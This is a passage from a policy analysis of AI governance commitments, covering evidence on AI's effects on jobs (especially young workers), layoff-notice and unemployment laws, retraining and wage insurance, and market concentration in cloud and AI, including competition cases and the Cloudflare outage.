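This matters for the comparison with the Report because a measure can't be matched to a risk unless it's clear which risk it concerns. A company that promises "human oversight" of its AI might be trying to prevent biased hiring, bad medical advice or loss of control, and a reader can't tell which. The second version of the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, which appeared in May 2026, has more structured questions, but according to Saeri and colleagues a company can still complete it without naming any risk it faces.

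They propose that all large companies report on a small set of core risks, plus others that depend on their industry and role in AI, and state which measure addresses which risk. As a precedent, they cite research finding that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after emissions reporting became compulsory. The parallel is imperfect because emissions are a quantity that outsiders can compare from year to year, whereas a company could repeat the same statement about job losses in every annual report.

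Judging companies by what they acknowledge can understate or overstate what they do about a risk. A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, or publish a good statement without changing its practices. An acknowledgement alone is level 1 on the scale of commitment.

The sample also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange at the time. Including OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have raised the figure for misalignment, given what their safety frameworks cover, but only slightly, because the percentages are based on a hundred companies.

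### What laws and policy documents cover

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 950 documents from AGORA with the list of 24 risks. AGORA, the archive that holds the text of the Seoul commitments, is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they chose after testing five models against six human reviewers. That test covered only six documents, according to CSET.

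The project has since grown to about 1,000 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs it, the five risks covered by the fewest documents include power centralisation, environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort, the entry closest to copyright. The five covered by the most include privacy, security flaws in AI systems and unreliable performance. Misalignment is in neither group, nor is inequality and unemployment, so both are among the 14 risks in between.

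"Governance failure" also appears in the top five, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against relying on that result because the model misapplied the category.

The project measures how much a document discusses a risk, on a scale from 1 to 3. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that good coverage requires clear and specific references and several sentences of description. The score doesn't depend on whether the document requires anyone to act, so a bill that discusses privacy at length and never passes could score as well as a law with fines.

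Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal, so the results are weak evidence about Europe or China. Many of the documents are also only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the model tends to find coverage where there is little or none. The high scores are therefore less reliable than the low ones, and the model is unlikely to have missed much about power centralisation.

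The most important limitation is that AGORA typically excludes general laws that happen to affect AI. Competition law applies to a dominant AI company whether or not it mentions AI, and the same is true of rules on redundancy pay, power station emissions and copyright. Part of the apparent gap may come from this choice of documents. The choice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AGORA also leaves out general privacy laws, yet privacy is among the risks with the widest coverage.

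## What has been agreed on jobs and wages?

The Report describes several ways general-purpose AI could change work. AI can raise a worker's output, for example by helping a lawyer draft contracts faster. It can take over tasks that employers pay people to do, and it can create new ones, such as checking the work of AI agents. It can also shift income from labour to capital, because a firm that replaces staff with software pays the software's owners instead of its employees.

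Economists disagree about the net effect partly because it depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to translate a page, and the price falls with it. Translators have as much work as before if customers then order twice as many pages, but a quarter less if customers order only 50% more (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Nobody knows in advance how customers in each market will respond, or how many new tasks will appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so early figures could look worse than the eventual outcome.

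The best-known figures in the International AI Safety Report are estimates that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Both come from one study, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in January 2024, before the Report came out. The IMF's economists looked at the tasks in each occupation and at what AI might do with them, so "affect" includes helping a worker as well as replacing one. They expected roughly half of the affected jobs in advanced economies to benefit.

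*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of predictions about which occupations AI will affect and finds that they differ markedly because of the researchers' assumptions. Predictions since 2021 mostly agree that physical work is less exposed to AI. Data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude point to high exposure in teaching, coaching and advising, which many people would have expected to be fairly safe.

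### What has happened to employment so far?

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

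| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | About +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |

These figures show no mass unemployment. But among workers aged 22–25, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the younger group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so its shortfall barely affects the total.

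The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations; young people already in those jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to assist them. Base pay hardly changed, so for now the effect on jobs is easier to see than any effect on wages.

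The result depends a good deal on whether the analysis adjusts for education. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After the economists adjusted for each occupation's share of college graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But AI may also reduce young people's employment by replacing what they learn at college, in which case the adjustment for education removes part of AI's effect.

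Timing is another difficulty. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging around the pandemic, but reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their old relative position, and the later decline took them below it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they also argue that higher interest rates affect employment in general but poorly explain a fall concentrated among young workers in exposed jobs. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

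The paper doesn't present its figures as proof that AI caused the decline. ADP's clients include too many large firms and manufacturers to represent the whole economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

Other data give a mixed picture:

- Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), they found that these firms cut early-career hiring by 22%, starting in 2023. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.
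- *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) draws on 750 million Chinese job advertisements. Exposed occupations are contracting faster than the tasks within them, which may mean that some of the tasks are moving into other jobs.
- *AI and the Two Margins of Work* looks for an effect on the payrolls of whole industries and finds none up to early 2026. The estimated difference linked to exposure was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. The same paper concedes that at this stage a slow effect and no effect would look alike in payroll totals.

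On balance, the data are consistent with AI having made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but they do not prove it. In testimony that the Office of Senator Banks (2026) summarised in July, the economist Liya Palagashvili similarly said that the figures look more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that part of the slowdown may predate generative AI. Many of the measures discussed below are for people who lose a job, so they could miss young people trying to enter an occupation, who show the clearest signs of harm.

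### What has come of the agreed measures?

The signatories of the Paris Statement only recognised the need for observatories of work, but a network does exist. *AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026) describes a voluntary platform launched at the summit, which the OECD runs with the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. It brings together publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profits to compare methods and share evidence.

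One of its members, AI@Work Labs, is a network of five research groups in France, the UK, Canada, Brazil and Poland. Its first annual report, from January 2026, contains a review of existing research, a survey of the five groups about their own work, and plans for joint projects. The groups want to study how people experience AI in particular workplaces, especially staff who aren't managers. Payroll records can't show this, so the work could be useful. After a year, however, the network had produced little that would help a labour ministry identify which jobs were disappearing.

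The Asia Group lists the playbook on workforce development among the New Delhi summit's results, along with the voluntary principles for reskilling. But in May 2026, three months after the summit, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of documents, included the principles and not the playbook. The playbook may be available elsewhere.

Usage data have delivered the most, although most of the useful releases came before the companies' pledge at New Delhi. Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude by occupation and task, in early 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used four releases, of which only the one from April 2026 came after the summit. They used the index to separate automation from assistance, which is their best evidence on how AI affects young workers. OpenAI has also released usage data. The signatories have until June 2027 to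 publish what they promised.

These data also go out of date quickly. The conversations in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* took place before Claude became better at writing code on its own in early 2026. A student who used them to judge programmers' prospects would be relying on data from a weaker model than employers can now buy.

Ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, made two further agreements in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. The *AI Prosperity Objectives* (G20, 2026) list nine aims that the ministers would "seek to" pursue, including AI training, apprenticeships, lifelong learning and the voluntary sharing of information about how AI is changing occupations. The objectives contain nothing on income for people who lose their jobs. They set no amounts or dates, so they score 1 on the scale of commitment, as the Seoul ministers' promise to promote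 AI education did for the same reason.

One of the nine aims, to expand early-career routes into AI-related occupations, does suit the evidence on young workers. The routes include apprenticeships and courses that "may be tied to hiring commitments". A firm commitment by employers to hire their trainees would directly address the shortage of entry-level jobs, but the word "may" means each country can decide whether to ask for one.

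Companies can sign a matching pledge, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which commits them to invest in training and reskilling "on a voluntary basis". This looks like level 3, but a company that already runs a training course meets the pledge on the day it signs, so level 1 seems fairer here as well. If the pledge specified a budget or a number of training places, it would be a matching measure.

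The United States, which hosted the meeting, wanted little more than this. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a White House official said beforehand that the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

### What would these measures do for one worker?

Suppose an insurance company in Sacramento replaces 60 claims handlers with AI in autumn 2027. One of the handlers is 52 and earned $50,000 a year.

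An observatory might count her lost job or interview her about it. If California had a good workforce playbook, officials could use it to plan courses for people like her. The published usage data might have shown months earlier that insurers were using AI to process claims, but not that her employer was about to dismiss anyone. She might find a training place under the G20 objectives if a government or company had chosen to pay for one. None of these measures would pay her rent while she trained or make up the difference in pay if her next job paid $40,000.

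Monitoring therefore doesn't protect workers by itself. It could help the next group of claims handlers, but only if the government had a programme ready for them.

Suppose a 23-year-old graduate would have applied for a junior post in the same department, but the company stops advertising it. Nobody has dismissed him, so he wouldn't appear in any count of layoffs, and he might never find out that AI was the reason.

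### Notice of layoffs caused by AI

Some American states have gone further than any international text. California already required employers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. A new law, described in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), adds that if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoff, the notice must identify the job functions it will take over. A state department must publish quarterly summaries and report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

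The original bill would have required 90 days' notice when an employer displaced 25 workers or a quarter of its workforce. Firms with more than 100 workers would have had to give displaced staff first claim on other vacancies. Employers would also have had to notify the state when they stopped hiring for a kind of job because of AI. Legislators removed all of these provisions during 2026. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employment law firm Littler, confirms that the final version does not change the existing notice period, penalties or size of layoff covered.

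The claims handler would therefore get the 60 days she was already entitled to, plus an explanation. The graduate would get nothing, because the duty to report a hiring freeze is gone. That duty was arguably the bill's most valuable source of information, since the payroll evidence points to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. It would probably have been the hardest part to enforce, because a firm can always give another reason for not filling a post.

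The law reaches level 5 because failing to give notice carries a penalty of up to $500 a day, but it only imposes a duty to inform. Lawmakers had good reason to want the information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for legislators, says policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes.

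New York's experience suggests that a question on a form may not supply such data. Since 2025, the state has asked employers to disclose whether a layoff is related to AI, but no notice cited AI in the following year, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet employers across the United States attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The two figures cover different places and different kinds of statement, but they are hard to reconcile. Some employers may exaggerate the role of AI in public because it sounds better than weak sales, and others may leave it off the form because they see no advantage in mentioning it.

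Connecticut has had a similar rule since October 2026. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner have proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June, and one of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, said it would also cover hiring and retraining. If the final text kept the hiring provision, it would produce better evidence than California's law.

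California also adopted companion laws on how employers use AI to manage people. *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* (Dent, 2026) describes limits on dismissals and on monitoring staff. These limits protect workers from bad decisions made by software, but a human manager can still decide to replace a whole department with AI.

### Unemployment benefits with a trigger

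CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that many recent bills in Congress focus on training. An exception is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced on 23 October 2026. It would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

This has the same form as the if-then commitments AI developers make about dangerous capabilities. It also helps with the evidence dilemma, because Congress could pass it without agreeing on whether mass unemployment is coming, and the extra benefits would cost nothing if the unemployment rate never jumped.

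The pandemic shows why legislators might want to prepare early. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million in the spring of 2020; the previous record was 695,000. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), by the workers' rights group NELP, argues that by then it was too late for sweeping reform of a system already known to be broken. Job losses from AI would probably arrive more slowly, but a benefits office can take years to replace its computers.

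AI could wipe out most of the work in a few occupations without moving the national jobless rate much, and a trigger based on that rate would then not extend the claims handler's benefits. Unemployment insurance also reaches fewer people than it should. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. Eligibility depends on past wages, so a graduate who has never had a job generally can't claim.

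### Do retraining and wage insurance work?

The Report found limited evidence that retraining works. Some of the older evidence is fairly strong, but the results are mixed, and none of it concerns workers replaced by general-purpose AI.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that offered training and income support to people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so which of several similar workers got help was more or less a matter of luck. Over ten years, those who got help earned nearly $50,000 more in total, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end, so the training seems to have lost its value over time.

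Randomised trials are the strongest test of training programmes, and their results vary a lot by type of programme. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials of courses that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry. Participants' earnings rose by 12–34%. These courses screened applicants and gave participants a lot of personal support, which would be difficult to do for millions of people. Fortson and colleagues (2017) evaluated the main federal training programme in 28 areas of the United States and found no gain in earnings from its training funds over 30 months.

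Wage insurance tops up the pay of a displaced worker who takes a worse-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for people aged 50 and over, which paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. On these terms, the claims handler, moving from $50,000 to $40,000, would receive $5,000 a year for two years. She couldn't claim it, because the programme covered only jobs lost to trade and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

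Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who were just old enough to qualify with people who were slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. The economists concluded that the scheme paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

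That result is encouraging, but no summit text mentions wage insurance. The policy also depends on there being another job to take, so it would help much less if AI reduced the demand for office staff everywhere. The graduate has no previous wage to insure, so an apprenticeship would help him more.

### Taxing capital and sharing its returns

Governments raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so if AI shifts income from labour to capital, they would have less money for benefits and retraining just as more people needed them. They could respond by raising taxes on profits or capital gains, or by setting up a public wealth fund, which holds shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them part of the returns. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue.

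Developers have also discussed such ideas. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) presented proposals for debate, including training grants, a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for people displaced by AI, taxes on the use of AI, and national wealth funds with stakes in the industry. Anthropic deserves credit for including some that would cost it money. But proposing government action counts only as level 1 for the company.

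Each idea has problems. A tax on AI use would fall on a nurse who uses AI to save an hour of paperwork as well as on an insurer that uses it to replace staff. A wealth fund takes years to build up, unless a government borrows to buy shares or requires companies to hand some over. A small dividend also wouldn't replace a salary.

### Should governments act alone?

There is a good case for leaving jobs and wages to national policy. Countries differ in their benefits, labour laws and types of work, so a rule that suits France could be useless in India. Voters pay for unemployment benefits through their taxes and can reasonably expect to decide how generous those benefits are. National and state laws also let governments try different policies and learn from each other. New York's form seems to have failed, but no treaty had committed other governments to using it.

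A country can also do most of this alone. The United States could bring back wage insurance whether or not China did the same. By contrast, if a developer released a dangerous model, the model could harm people even in countries that regulated their own companies strictly. On this view, the summit declarations' low grades on jobs aren't much of a failing, because governments did not need to agree on anything.

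Taxes on capital are an exception, because companies can move profits to wherever the rate is lowest. To limit this, more than 130 governments backed a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals in 2021, but American multinationals have since won an exemption from its main rules. That exemption would be a serious gap in any plan to tax AI profits, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

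The argument for national policy is weakest for countries that sell services abroad. Suppose the insurer had employed its 60 claims handlers in Nairobi. California's law wouldn't entitle them to notice, and an American wage insurance scheme wouldn't cover them. The savings would go to the insurer and the company that supplied the AI, probably both in the United States, while Kenya would lose the wages and the income tax on them. Kenya's government would have to help more people with less money because of a decision made in another country.

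*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that automation may disrupt development paths that have worked elsewhere. Several African countries hope to win a larger share of the $300 billion market for outsourced business services, but much of this is the kind of office work that AI now does well. IMF data suggest that advanced economies are better able to cushion the effect on jobs, even though a larger share of their jobs is exposed. The effect on poorer countries could still be positive, for example if AI lets a small firm in Nairobi compete for work that used to need a large staff.

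A government that can't afford better policies on jobs and wages would need international help. This could be money for retraining and benefits, or a share of the tax on profits that AI companies earn from customers abroad. The G20's nine objectives don't include either form of help.

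## What has been agreed on market concentration and shared points of failure?

The Report treats market concentration and single points of failure as one risk, because a market with few suppliers leaves many customers relying on the same one. But the two harms are different, and either can occur without the other. A company with market power can charge too much, neglect innovation or decide alone how a technology will work, all while its systems run perfectly. A correlated failure, in which many users lose the same system at once, can happen even if the supplier charges low prices and keeps innovating.

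Market concentration and shared points of failure can each occur without the other. A thousand small firms that build on one free model have no market power, yet a flaw in that model would affect them all. A dominant supplier could in principle run a separate system for each hospital, so that if one failed, the others would keep working. A policy that addresses one problem may therefore do nothing about the other.

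### Ten hospitals and one supplier

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to read scans, and each hospital's system is down 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year. The table compares ten independent suppliers, one shared supplier, and one shared supplier that is ten times as reliable.

| | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier | One shared supplier, ten times as reliable |
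|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Variance of that number | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% | 0.1% |

The average is the same in the first two columns (10 × 0.01 = 0.1). The variance, which measures how widely the number varies around its average, is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 with independent suppliers. With a shared supplier, the number down is either zero or ten, so the variance is 10² × 0.01 × 0.99, which is ten times greater.

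Sharing a supplier also means fewer days on which any hospital has an outage. But shared outages do more harm, because a hospital that loses its system can usually send urgent scans to a neighbour, and it can't when the neighbours are down too. If the harm at each hospital didn't depend on what happened elsewhere, a shared supplier would be no worse than separate ones.

The third column shows the best case for a big supplier, which can afford more engineers and spare servers than a small one. The variance is about the same as with ten independent suppliers, and the average is lower, but all ten hospitals would still go down at the same time for about nine hours in a typical year.

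The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is far too low for real suppliers, because they are never fully independent. If all ten rent servers from one cloud company that fails 0.1% of the time, they will all fail together at least that often, however many there are. Their models may also share weaknesses. According to the 2026 Report, separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so a fault or an attack that affects one might affect others.

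### Why so few companies build the leading models

The January 2025 Report attributes market concentration mainly to the cost of training. It cites estimates of $930 for the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and $191 million for Gemini six years later, an increase of about 200,000-fold. It projected that the cost of a single model would pass $1 billion by 2027.

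A developer pays for training once, and each answer afterwards costs little. A $200 million training run costs $200 per customer with a million customers, and $2 with a hundred million. A larger company can therefore charge less and still make more money. It also collects more conversations, which it can use to train the next model. If a small rival does well, one of the large companies may buy it.

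*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) also explains market concentration by users' habits. People tend to use a single interface for everything, so a specialised model may struggle to find customers even if it is the best in its field.

### Has concentration fallen since the Report?

According to the Report, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the cloud market, although the caption of its chart gives more than three-quarters. Developers depend on this market because most of them rent the computers they use to train and run models. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) updates a more consistent series published by Synergy Research Group, a market analyst.

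| Company | Share of world cloud market, Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | Not listed | 3% |
| Anthropic | Not listed | 2% |

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* shows the combined share of the top three cloud providers rising from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025. Their 2026 shares add up to 61% again, so the rise has stopped, at least for now. Their combined sales still grew by about half in a year, as the whole market grew by 55% to $168 billion a quarter. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

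Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and under American merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The world cloud market scores only about 1,350, but a British bank can't always treat a supplier in Asia as an alternative. The UK's competition regulator put Amazon and Microsoft at 30–40% each of British cloud spending. Even at 30% each, those two companies alone would bring the British score to 1,800.

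Figures on the market for models are less reliable. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a concentration index of nearly 2,800. Two years earlier, Menlo had put OpenAI at 50%. The market seems highly concentrated but without a secure leader, and customers who can leave the largest supplier that quickly have some protection against high prices.

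The cost of entering the market keeps rising. Fortune reported that Anthropic, as it prepared to go public, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a November 2026 filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A new company would have to persuade investors to back spending on a similar scale or find a much cheaper way to train models.

### Do cheap models and open weights solve the problem?

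The market is arguably correcting itself. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A customer who finds the leading model too expensive can therefore wait a few months and run one nearly as good for much less, which would prevent any company from charging monopoly prices for long.

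The short lag also casts some doubt on the Report's explanation that the leaders benefit from data from their conversations with users. If that advantage were decisive, developers with far fewer users should be falling further behind. Either the data matter less than the Report suggests, or the followers get something similar another way, such as by training on the leaders' output.

The usual reply is that competition among models does little to reduce their dependence on a few suppliers of cloud computing and chips. A hospital that downloads a large open-weight model will probably still rent servers from one of the same three cloud companies. There is even less choice in chipmaking. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would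 hurt nearly every developer at once.

Falling prices are also weak evidence of who controls decisions. A company can sell its model cheaply and still decide which political questions the model will answer, or which customers may use it. Published weights reduce this control, because users can retrain the model. But the supply of these weights depends on a few companies, which can stop publishing whenever they choose.

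Open weights can reduce the risk of correlated failure in some ways and increase it in others. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can still use it when the developer's servers go down. But if the model has a security flaw, every other hospital running it has the same flaw, and each must install the fix itself. A developer that hosts its model can fix it for all customers in an afternoon, but it can also break the model for all of them just as quickly.

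### What the competition authorities agreed

At the summits, governments addressed this risk only in one obscure phrase, in Paris. The competition authorities of the EU, the UK and the United States had already been more specific in a joint statement in July 2024. They warned that a few companies might control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that AI needs, that large technology companies might extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships between the two groups could make both problems worse. They set out three principles (fair dealing, interoperability and choice) and committed to using their available powers before the harm became irreversible.

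The statement is level 1 by the standard applied to the summit texts, because nobody could check whether an authority had kept its word. That rating is a little harsh, since the authorities' powers include fines and blocking mergers. The statement is mainly about competition, with a short section on risks to consumers such as deceptive practices, and does not cover outages. Three of the four officials who signed it had left office by the end of January 2025, and their agencies have mostly acted separately since.

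### Cloud cases in Britain and the EU

The remaining signatory, Sarah Cardell, runs the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In 2025, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power in cloud services. Customers faced "egress fees" for moving their data out and technical barriers to using two clouds together. Microsoft's licensing terms also made its software less attractive on rival clouds. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which lets the regulator impose binding rules on a company's conduct.

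In March 2026 the CMA's board took a milder course. It accepted voluntary steps from Amazon and Microsoft on fees and interoperability, and opened an investigation into only Microsoft's business software. *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*, a newsletter from the law firm Slaughter and May, lists the government's instruction to the regulator to focus on economic growth among the reasons. Tech Policy Press stresses that the commitments are not binding, and reports complaints from smaller cloud providers that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants.

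The voluntary steps have had some effect. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had linked their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's, and dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider. The CMA still wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds and move whole systems more easily, and it hasn't ruled out a full investigation.

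This is level 3, a real matching measure, although its importance is easy to exaggerate. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a hospital with 500 terabytes of scans would have paid $25,000 to move them to another cloud. Rewriting its software for the new cloud could cost many times that. The direct links may matter more, because they make it practical to keep a second cloud ready, which helps against outages as well as high prices.

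The software investigation deals more directly with AI. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for products including Windows and Office, and wants to check whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling. Designation alone wouldn't change anything for a company that wants to use another assistant in Word, because the CMA would still have to write and impose specific rules.

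The EU has taken a stricter approach. The Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. In 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure, even though neither meets the Act's usual numerical thresholds (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers (European Commission, 2026). If it confirms this, they will have six months to comply. They would face limits on favouring their own products and would have to let customers move data and connect rival services (Foo, *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*).

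The final decision has taken longer than expected. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft existed and that the announcement would come in November. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, still described the designation as upcoming, citing Reuters.

If the Commission goes ahead, Amazon and Microsoft will have level 5 duties as cloud companies, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Act as adopted in 2022 covers ten kinds of service, including search engines and virtual assistants, but not general-purpose AI models. OpenAI or Anthropic would gain some protection as customers of a gatekeeper but take on no duties as suppliers.

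### Partnerships and exclusive deals

Cloud companies have also invested heavily in AI developers, which then spend much of the money on cloud services. Regulators have found these partnerships hard to deal with under merger law, because the investor doesn't buy the company. The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger it could review, since Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. It had reached similar conclusions about Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic.

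In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on how such partnerships can make it costly for a developer to change cloud provider and can give the investor sensitive information about a rival. The report is level 2, a study.

An American court has gone further. In a case that began over search engines, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. He included Gemini to stop Google from extending its dominance into AI. The Justice Department had earlier dropped a demand that Google sell its AI investments, and Mehta refused to order the sale of its Chrome browser. The order binds only Google, but it reaches level 5 because it imposes an enforceable duty about market power in AI.

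None of these cases addresses the Report's warning that large companies buy up promising rivals. Some recent deals avoid an ordinary takeover. In June 2025, for example, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive.

### The day Cloudflare failed

On 18 November 2025, many people could not open ChatGPT or Claude. Different companies make the two and run them on different computers, but both relied on Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, speeding it up and blocking attacks.

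Cloudflare published an explanation that same day. Its engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused it to produce duplicate entries in a file that helps Cloudflare tell people from bots. The file doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to machines around the world, where it exceeded a fixed size limit in the software that read it and the software crashed. The engineers first suspected an attack. Traffic was mostly flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal after nearly six.

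An office that used ChatGPT and kept Claude as a backup could have lost access to both within minutes because both relied on Cloudflare, even though neither model had a fault. Neither AI market shares nor developers' tests of their models would have revealed this danger. Splitting OpenAI into five companies would not have prevented it if all five had used Cloudflare. To discover the danger, a customer would have had to ask each supplier what it depended on, which few customers are in a position to do.

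A three-hour chatbot outage is mostly a nuisance, but it would be more serious for a hospital that had dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand. More organisations will presumably be in that position over time.

### Financial regulators' rules on critical suppliers

EU financial regulators happened to publish their first list of critical technology suppliers on the day of the outage. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets them supervise companies that are not banks but whose failure could disrupt the financial system. The list had 19 names, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. It did not include Cloudflare or any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

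The law could apply to an AI developer, and a later list may well include one. It covers digital services in general, and the criteria include how many financial firms rely on a supplier for important work and how easily they could replace it. Indirect reliance also counts, so a developer could qualify if banks use its model through Microsoft's cloud.

Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and demand information, with daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover if it refuses. These powers are level 5. If supervisors recommend a change, such as a second data centre, the supplier may decline and explain why. As a last resort, regulators could then order banks to suspend their use of the service. The threat isn't very credible against a supplier that no bank can do without, because a suspension might cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

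The registers of technology contracts that every bank must keep may turn out to be the most useful part of these rules. Regulators used them to draw up the list. The Report found no method for modelling how one model's failure would spread. Any such method would need a record of who depends on whom, and the registers are the beginnings of one for European finance.

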